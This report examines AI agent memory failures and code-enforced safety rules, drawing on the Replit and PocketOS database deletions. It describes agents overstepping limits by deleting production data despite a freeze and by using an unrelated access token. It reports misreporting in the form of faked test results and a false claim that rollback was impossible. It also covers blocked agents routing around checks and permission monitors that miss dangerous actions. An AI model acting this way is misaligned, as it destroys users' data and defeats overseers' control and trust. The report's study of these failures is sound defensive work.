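Keeping a copy of the full history on disk may not make up for what compaction removes. Salle and colleagues saved the whole context to a file and told the agent where to find it. Scores on the research-paper benchmark stayed about the same for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The test didn't measure whether agents followed rules, but a saved copy would probably help little with that too. An agent looks something up when it notices a gap, and nothing seems to be missing from a summary that leaves out the instruction to wait. OpenClaw keeps the full history, so Yue's instruction was probably still on the Mac mini while the agent was deleting her email.

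Another approach is to prune some of the context and leave the rest unchanged. Salle and colleagues tried removing old tool outputs, such as the contents of files the agent had read, while keeping the user's messages word for word. Scores stayed close to those with ordinary summaries. This seems to suit an inbox, where nearly all the text comes from the emails rather than the user. But the agent then has to keep its own record of the emails it has already judged. Pruning also only postpones the problem, and in this experiment ordinary summarising took over when the context filled up again.

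Deleting parts of a conversation can lose instructions just as summarizing it can. Wang and colleagues tested one method that keeps only the five latest messages and another that deletes words it rates as unimportant. Neither preserved more than 0.4% of instructions given at the start. In Chen's comparison, discarding the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of runs, while a method that always kept the first message led to none. That method protects a rule only if the user states it in the first message, and Yue gave hers partway through a session.

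## Outdated and over-trusted memories in two experiments

Yue's agent seems to have lost an instruction that still applied. An agent can also keep a note that is no longer true, or use a note for something its source never permitted. Two experiments from August 2026 measured the harm. In one, agents with outdated notes did worse than agents with no notes. In the other, agents acted on claims that no user had approved.

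### When the right answer changes

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that has to choose a tool for each task. A hidden setting determines which tool works, so the agent can learn the right choice only from results. Each run has 160 tasks in four phases of 40. What the agent learns early on is correct in the first two phases, wrong in the third and correct again in the fourth. Fixed code made the choices instead of a language model, so that differences in the results could come only from the memory.

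The table shows the average success rate in the third phase over 50 runs.

| Memory | What it does | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent chooses without notes | 30.9% |
| Append-only | Keeps every entry in use | 21.0% |
| Newest entry | Replaces an entry when the agent succeeds in a new way | 21.0% |
| Clear on failure | Wipes the whole memory when a task fails | 79.6% |
| TEPA | Withdraws only the entry that results contradict | 95.0% |

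A second version, in which the agent opened real data files with real software tools, gave almost the same results.

Notes can do more harm than good because the agent follows them instead of trying something else. Suppose that up-to-date notes would raise the success rate by $b$ compared with no notes. If the agent also retrieves an outdated note in a share $\xi$ of tasks and follows it in a share $\eta$ of those, it loses $\xi\eta$. The memory is worse than none when

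$$\xi\eta > b$$

As an invented example, suppose good notes raise an agent's success rate by 30 percentage points. If the agent retrieves an outdated note in half of its tasks and follows it 80% of the time, it loses 40 points and ends up 10 points below an agent without notes.

### A supplier that moves its delivery day

An example shows why keeping the newest entry, the seemingly obvious remedy, failed here. An office agent books a weekly delivery from a supplier that accepts only Tuesdays. After six successful bookings, the supplier switches to Thursdays without telling anyone, and its booking system starts rejecting Tuesday bookings.

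With append-only memory, the agent sees six entries in favour of Tuesday and books Tuesday again. The newest-entry memory in this experiment stored only successes, so it leaves out the refused booking. Its newest entry still gives Tuesday, and the agent repeats the mistake the following week. The agent would have to book a Thursday to learn that Thursdays work, but it doesn't try because it follows its own note. An agent without notes sometimes picks Thursday.

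If the supplier had announced the change by email, the newest-entry memory would have worked. Zhou and colleagues also tested the memories on questions from an existing benchmark in which the text states each new fact outright. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 89.0% correctly with either the newest-entry memory or TEPA, and 58.3% with append-only memory.

TEPA learns from failures as well. For each entry it counts the successes $s$ and the failures $f$, and estimates the chance that the entry is still right as

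$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA withdraws an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results. With this test alone, the Tuesday entry, which has six successes on record, would stay until the sixteenth refusal, when $q$ reaches 7/24, or about 0.29. To react faster, TEPA also withdraws an entry if fewer than 34% of recent results were successes, once it has at least three results. If "recent" means the last three bookings, one success and two refusals give 33%, so the entry is withdrawn after the second refusal.

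The agent can then try other days. After three successful Thursday bookings, $q$ for the new entry is 0.8, above the 0.6 TEPA requires before the agent may use it. The Tuesday entry moves to an archive, where people can still inspect it. It can return to use if the supplier goes back to Tuesdays.

### What withdrawal costs and where it fails

Even wiping the whole memory after a failure raised success from 21% to about 80%, so most of the improvement came from reacting to failures at all. Withdrawing only the contradicted entry added another 15 points, because the agent kept everything else it had learned.

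TEPA did slightly worse than append-only memory when nothing had gone wrong. It led by 16.7 points over the whole run and by 74 points in the third phase, so it must have been about 2 points behind on average in the other three. One likely reason is that it waits for several results before it relies on a new entry or returns to an old one.

It also failed only about two of the 40 tasks after the reversal, so it must have found the new answer almost immediately. A real agent that has to find the right delivery day by guessing would probably take longer.

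The method depends on recognising that two entries concern the same thing. Corrupting 20% of the labels that match entries to tasks lowered success in the third phase from 95% to 78%. Withdrawing entries can also do worse than keeping everything. On questions that require combining several facts, TEPA answered only 4% correctly and append-only memory 8%. In a test with very long histories, TEPA answered none correctly and append-only memory 35%.

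Changes can also be implicit. News that the supplier has closed its local depot makes the Tuesday rule doubtful, even though it doesn't mention delivery days. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for such cases. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, reports that agents tested on *STALE* frequently acted on outdated memories.

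In a simulation of changing user preferences, the current session already contained the user's latest feedback. After the preferences reversed, an agent with append-only memory got only 13.8% right, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory. Even the best memory, a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before relying on them, did no better overall than having no memory.

### Claims that gain authority

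A true note can also cause harm. Suppose an agent's memory contains the entry "The user lives in Seattle". The agent is allowed to update the address in the user's profile if the user said this, but not if a third party reported it and the user never confirmed it. Many memory systems rewrite conversations as short entries, and both cases can end up as the same sentence. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it authority collapse when a memory keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use.

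To measure it, they took 50 recorded customer service conversations and wrote seven pairs of variants for each, or 350 pairs. In the first variant of each pair, the user states a claim. In the second, the same claim comes only from another source, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. A later request is identical in both variants and leaves out a necessary detail, such as the address, so the agent has to get it from memory. Acting on the remembered detail is correct in the first variant and forbidden in the second.

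The researchers adapted the memory-writing instructions of widely used systems, including Mem0, LangMem and Letta, and added two sets of their own. They ran seven sets of instructions with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unapproved claim became a memory entry that implied more authority than its source had.

That count overstates how often the problem occurred. On average, 17.8% of the unapproved claims gained authority in this way, 8.2% kept their limits, and 74.0% never reached memory. But about two thirds of the claims that reached memory lost their limits. The one combination without a failure avoided it only because it stored none of the 350 claims.

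Better instructions reduced the share of unapproved claims that gained authority. The share was 55.8% when the researchers required the models to keep the claim, and 9.9% when they also asked for the speaker, the degree of certainty and any approval by the user.

### What a label changes

To see how agents use such entries, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models the finished entry and the later request. Some entries carried a label, which was "authorized" for the user's statements, "attested" for the assistant's statements and "unendorsed" for tool output. The table shows how often the models took the action.

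| What the model saw | Action forbidden | Action permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in words and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the models acted equally often whether or not they had permission. The general warning made them act less often in both cases, so it did not help them tell the two apart. The label did help, but a model can still disregard it. GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases even when the claim was correctly labeled, while the other six models did so in less than 2%.

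A final test covered the whole process, from the original conversation to the action. One model identified the message that supported each memory entry, and the sender's role determined the entry's label. The agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed about as many permitted tasks with labels (140) as without (139). That was only 40% of the permitted tasks, partly because many claims had never reached memory and labels could not restore them.

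Zero failures in 350 cases would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%. The limit is higher here because the cases come from 50 conversations and so are not independent. The labelling policy was also very simple. A company might want to trust its own stock database more than a web page, although both reach the agent as tool output.

### Notes without their conditions

In both experiments, a note stayed in memory after the conditions that made it valid no longer held. The note "Deliveries are on Tuesdays" was true until the supplier changed its schedule. "The user lives in Seattle" may stay true for years, but the report it came from was never permission to change the user's profile. Neither problem is visible in the note's wording, and the agent keeps retrieving the note because it is still relevant to the task. Conversation summaries cause a similar problem when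 they leave out a user's restrictions.

Neither remedy replaces the other. TEPA would leave a true claim like the Seattle entry in use, because nothing contradicts it. Labeling the user as the source does not help once the user has moved to Portland. Offline review could restore a missing source by checking the transcript, much as it corrected Claude's note about Mt. Moon.

Hostile text can also enter an agent's memory and persist across sessions.

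### Tracing an action to its source

If the agent books the wrong day, reading its notes may not be enough to fix the problem. Someone has to know which note led to the booking, where that note came from and what else the agent derived from it. If the agent also used the Tuesday note to write a staffing plan for the loading dock and a page about suppliers, deleting the note leaves both unchanged.

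Users may not know that a note exists. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries in real persistent memories, which found that the systems had created 96% of them without the user's authorization.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes source records to address this. The harness writes a record, which the agent cannot edit, whenever it moves content, for example when the agent reads a web page, saves a note, merges notes or acts. Each record identifies what went in, what came out, where it came from and how far to trust it. It also contains a short code computed from the previous record, so later tampering can be detected.

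The researchers tested their fault-tracing software on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. With complete records, the software found the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. This fell to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, and to 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. The researchers designed both the faults and the records, so real incidents will probably be harder to trace.

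The records take little time to write and little space to store. Writing one typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds, and the average size was 524 bytes, so a thousand of them take up about half a megabyte. Authority labels add more overhead because assigning them takes extra model calls. The harness also has to keep the original conversation for as long as any note depends on it, which uses storage and may conflict with a user's wish to have the conversation deleted.

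GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores each fact about a project with references to the lines of code that support it. Before using a fact, the agent checks it against those lines in the current version of the project, and it can store a correction if they no longer match. GitHub (2026) chose this method over an offline clean-up service, which it expected to be complex and expensive at its scale, and found that the checks added no significant delay.

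GitHub also planted false facts with irrelevant or non-existent references, and reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected them. In a separate comparison with real users, developers accepted 90% of the agent's proposed code changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. This comparison tested the whole memory system, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

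This approach suits software because the evidence is in the project. The office agent has no file that shows which day the supplier delivers, unless the supplier publishes its schedule. According to GitHub, even Copilot has to judge for itself whether a user's personal preferences still apply.

### Versions and rollback

According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the company's hosted agent service keeps every version of a note and logs which agent and session it came from. Developers can make a memory store read-only for agents that don't need to change it. The file system enforces this by rejecting any writes, so those agents can't save corrections there either.

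Restoring one note does not repair the others that the agent derived from it. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) therefore save a copy of the entire memory after every change and restore all of it at once. They tested this by asking the agent about an earlier state after it had seen later information. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.3% when it was only told to answer as if the later information did not exist, and 36.1% when the old memory was restored.

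Complete copies take up a lot of space. If the memory grows by one note of size $c$ at a time, the copies for $n$ notes add up to

$$c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

A thousand notes of one kilobyte each take up one megabyte, but their copies take up about 500 megabytes. Rolling back to an earlier version also removes every useful note the agent has written since. ChronoMem deletes the later versions, so nobody can reverse the rollback.

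Finding the right version is difficult too. Users can tell ChronoMem in ordinary words which state they want, for example by asking it to undo the update about a trip. On the same benchmark, it chose the correct version for only 20.5% of these requests, and its top five candidates included the correct version for 38.9%. A person should therefore confirm the version before the system restores it.

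Rollback does not cancel an order or recall an email. It can cause harm if an agent restarts from an earlier point and repeats a payment it has already made. Some of the removed material may remain on the server that runs the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which leftover cached data from a cancelled branch of work changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25.

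### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten error can last. Copilot deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, and the period may restart when the agent has checked an entry and used it. This rule doesn't require judging whether an entry is true, but it also deletes valid notes about rare tasks, such as closing the year-end accounts. It would not remove the Tuesday note, which the agent uses every week, unless a check exposed its error.

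Asking an agent to forget something may not delete it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, if a user asks the agent in the code editor to forget a memory stored in the cloud, the agent only lowers the memory's rating, and the user has to delete it in GitHub's settings. Complete deletion would also require removing the information from summaries, search indexes and every other note that contains it. Ding and colleagues point out that this is possible only if the system has recorded what each item was derived from, and that merging notes often destroys this record.

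Deletion also conflicts with auditing, because a permanent history keeps what the user wanted removed. Anthropic's service lets developers redact content from old versions. If they do, an investigator may be unable to see what was in the agent's memory when it acted.

### Research on storing and on discarding

Researchers have studied these controls less than storage. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, by the operations on stored information that each mainly addresses, and could count a work under more than one operation.

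| Operation | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

The survey covers only part of the field, and its searches deliberately looked for work on permissions, deletion and recovery, so the imbalance in the field as a whole may be larger. The imbalance is shrinking, though, as the share of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. None of the 435 works reported how often an agent recovers from corrupted memory or what resources recovery takes.

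## The Replit database deletion and rules enforced by code

An enforced rule is meant to stop a harmful action before it runs, whereas source records help people trace it afterwards. Interest in such rules grew after July 2025, when a coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its user had told it to change nothing.

### Nine days on Replit

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He was building an app for it on Replit, a platform where users describe software in ordinary words and an agent writes and runs the code. He enjoyed the first week. On July 18, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false test results, according to a report by The Register reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

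Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had acted without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can give a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour.

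The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, already explained that rollbacks include database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about rollbacks.

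Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". SaaStr connects these warnings to the freeze, while The Register quotes the remark after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. On July 20 he tried to impose a freeze again and wrote, "There is no way to enforce a code freeze in vibe coding apps". He reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

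### A second database instead of a twelfth warning

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports. Replit also began giving each app separate databases for development and production, "to prevent this categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this feature as in beta a few days later. The other changes were easier backup restoration, access to the documentation for the agent, and a planning mode in which users can discuss their project without the agent changing any code. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

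Until then, testing and live data had shared a single database, so a mistake during development could destroy customer records. SaaStr accepts some blame for not realising this.

Repeating an instruction can only make a violation less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent breaks a freeze with one command in 500. Over 300 commands, the chance of at least one violation is 45%. If eleven warnings cut the rate to one command in 5,000, the chance is still about 6%. With separate databases, the model is just as likely to issue a destructive command, but its session is connected only to the development database, so the command reaches test data.

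According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes can still reach live data when the user publishes a new version of the app, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database, such as deleted tables, to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them. The separation probably does not protect an outside database that the user has connected to the app.

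### From proposed action to decision

An enforced rule works in four steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a database command.
2. The harness holds the action back and looks up the rules for actions of that kind.
3. Software compares the action, and the current state of the system, with each rule's condition.
4. The harness runs the action, blocks it or asks a person to decide.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must all hold) and an enforcement (what happens then). The enforcement can end the task, ask the user, run a predefined action or return the decision to the model to reconsider.

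A rule for Lemkin's freeze could look like this:

```
rule @production_freeze
trigger
    run_sql
check
    freeze_is_on
    on_production_database
    !is_read_only
enforce
    stop
end
```

SQL is the language of database commands, and the exclamation mark means "not". A developer must write a short function for each condition. The function `freeze_is_on` should read a switch that only Lemkin can change. If it searched the conversation for his instruction instead, a bad summary of the conversation could turn the freeze off, as may have happened with Yue's inbox.

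| Action proposed during the freeze | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete a production table with the SQL tool | Stopped |
| Count the companies in the production database | Runs, because it only reads |
| Run a Python script that connects to production and deletes the table | Runs, because the trigger covers only the SQL tool |
| Tell the hosting company's servers to delete the whole storage volume | Runs, because it involves no SQL |
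| Edit the live app so that it deletes old records itself | Runs, because the rule does not cover code |

In April 2026 another agent, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, used the fourth of these routes to reach data at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into a login problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and all backups on that volume with a single request. A rule that checked only database commands would not have caught this request.

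Developers can cover more routes by moving the check closer to the data. If the agent's database account can only read, neither the SQL tool nor a script using that account can delete anything. Protecting the storage volume requires restricting the token, and only the hosting company can enforce that restriction. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, beneath every program the agent starts. It stopped 78 of 106 tasks that had been unsafe without it. In the other 28, the agent caused the harm without triggering a rule. The rules also fired in 16% of tasks that were already safe.

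### AgentSpec's tests

Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 types and wrote a rule for each type. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two types are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the expected flaw. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, the type closest to the Replit case, so the rule for that type was not tested.

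In tests with a robot agent, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose average run lasted 25 seconds.

OpenAI's o1 model could also write the rules, and those it wrote caught 87% of the risky programs. Some of these rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones. For the robot, a vague request to prevent unsafe pouring produced a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

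### Harm prevented and work blocked

A rule that blocks everything prevents all harm, so an evaluation also has to count the legitimate work that a rule stops. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did this for a simulated airline's customer service agent. The agent's tools carried out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy prohibited. The researchers counted a block as wrong if the reference solution included the blocked action.

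| Rule | Blocks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Respect the limits of basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Keep the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

All five rules were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same result for the same action in the same situation, but the baggage rule's results were nearly always wrong.

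Four of the rules together (without the one on economy fares) raised the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat found nearly the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Blocking a prohibited cancellation can raise success because the cancellation would leave the booking in the wrong state and fail the task. The agent also received an explanation for each blocked action, which may account for part of the gain.

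Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records agent. They judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%), mostly with simple checks. Without such checks, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of runs, even though their instructions included all the requirements. With the checks, task success rose in every test, though sometimes only slightly. For the in-car assistant, it rose from 59% to 72%.

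Code could not enforce requirements about tone, made-up information or common sense. One airline rule prohibits offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot easily detect what counts as asking. A developer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would deny it to customers who phrase the request differently.

Other results are less favourable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which enforcement intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. When blocked, the agents found other unsafe routes or made up user identities to get past a login check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own rule checks. The results probably depend largely on whether a blocked agent can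 find a permitted way to finish the task.

A developer can replay old sessions and count the actions a new rule would have stopped, but the agent in those sessions never had to respond to a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that such logs may not reveal how often the rule, once in force, will block actions wrongly or miss ones it should block. Developers therefore have to test the agent with the rule switched on.

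A rule can also block too much or too little, depending on how broad its condition is. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that read a record and act on it after another program may have changed it. A rule that blocked the action after any change in the system stopped 100% of harmless cases, one that reacted to any change in the record stopped 80%, and one that checked only the facts that made the action safe stopped none. All three prevented every unsafe action that the developers had described in advance, but the narrowest rule missed all five additional hazards outside its stated conditions.

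### The work of keeping rules

Someone has to foresee each hazard, and the PocketOS case shows how easily an unexpected route can remain open. Rules can also interfere with each other or with emergency measures. A restore changes the production database, so a freeze that covered every route would have blocked the rollback that recovered Lemkin's data unless it made an exception for restores. That exception would need its own condition, because restoring an old copy discards newer records.

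Users add exceptions to rules that get in their way. In Claude Code, they can let chosen commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had added such an exception for shell commands by June, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these exceptions allow any Python script, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

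The rules are software too and can contain bugs. In Reddy and colleagues' tests with a retail agent, whose tools already checked most requests, a mistake in the added rules blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. Their system also allows an action if the rule's code crashes. That avoids needless blocks in customer service, but blocking the action would be safer during a production freeze.

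### Approvals that people stop reading

A person asked to approve an action can judge cases the rule's author never considered, but only if they read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

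Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

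Since August 2026, Claude Code's default on most individual and team plans has been auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the riskier actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In Anthropic's March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

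Auto mode runs outside the agent, but a model makes its decisions, so they are less predictable than a coded condition. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic, which sells the product and designed the comparison with people, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

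People do read some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A developer could therefore use code to block the few actions that should never happen, let routine ones run, and ask people only about larger decisions.

### What a narrow rule can guarantee

These drawbacks matter most for large collections of rules. A developer can thoroughly test a single narrow rule in code, for example by trying to delete a production table during a freeze and checking that the command fails. Unlike with a written rule, the developer can then rely on getting the same result next month, regardless of how long the conversation is or which model proposes the command, as long as nobody changes the rule's code or the systems it depends on.

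A narrow rule also works when a user tries to persuade the agent to break it. In one of the airline tasks, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy prohibits. Agents with the cancellation rule handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while no setup without the rules succeeded more than once in 16. The software checked the booking directly, so the customer's lie didn't affect the result.

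Better models reduce the need for rules enforced by code but don't eliminate it. In Hong and colleagues' airline tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%. Newer models will probably do better, but a company that cannot tolerate a single deletion gains more from removing the agent's ability to delete.

Written rules are still useful because they can cover many cases at once. An agent that obeys "change nothing during the freeze" will not make changes through the Python script, the storage volume, the app's code or any route that nobody has thought of. A rule enforced by code covers fewer cases but does not depend on the agent's obedience, so developers have good reason to use both.

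### Who answers for a failure

PocketOS used a model from Anthropic, a harness from Cursor and storage from the hosting company Railway. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's system wiped the backups along with the database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. But PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. A more cautious model, a check in the harness, a weaker token or a delay before deletion could each have prevented the loss, so each party can blame the others.

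Even within a single product, the rules can come from several sources. Anthropic writes the default rules for auto mode, a customer's administrators can add prohibitions, and individual developers can add exceptions. Requests for approval can also leave a person on record as approving a decision they may not have read. If a developer approves a deletion as the sixtieth request of the day, the log shows human consent, although Anthropic's experiment suggests the developer had little chance of noticing the danger.

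Hong and colleagues write that when an agent acts for a company, the risk falls mainly on the company that operates it. They cite Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal ordered in 2024 to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled. The ruling decided what the customer was owed, but not how the company and its suppliers should share the cost. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows claims against the makers of defective components. The directive would not help a business like PocketOS, because only individuals can claim and it does not cover data used for professional purposes.

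Businesses therefore depend largely on their contracts and on what a supplier chooses to offer, such as Replit's refund. A contract could at least make each safeguard the responsibility of the party that can enforce it. For example, only Railway could have made its servers keep the backups after a request to delete the volume.
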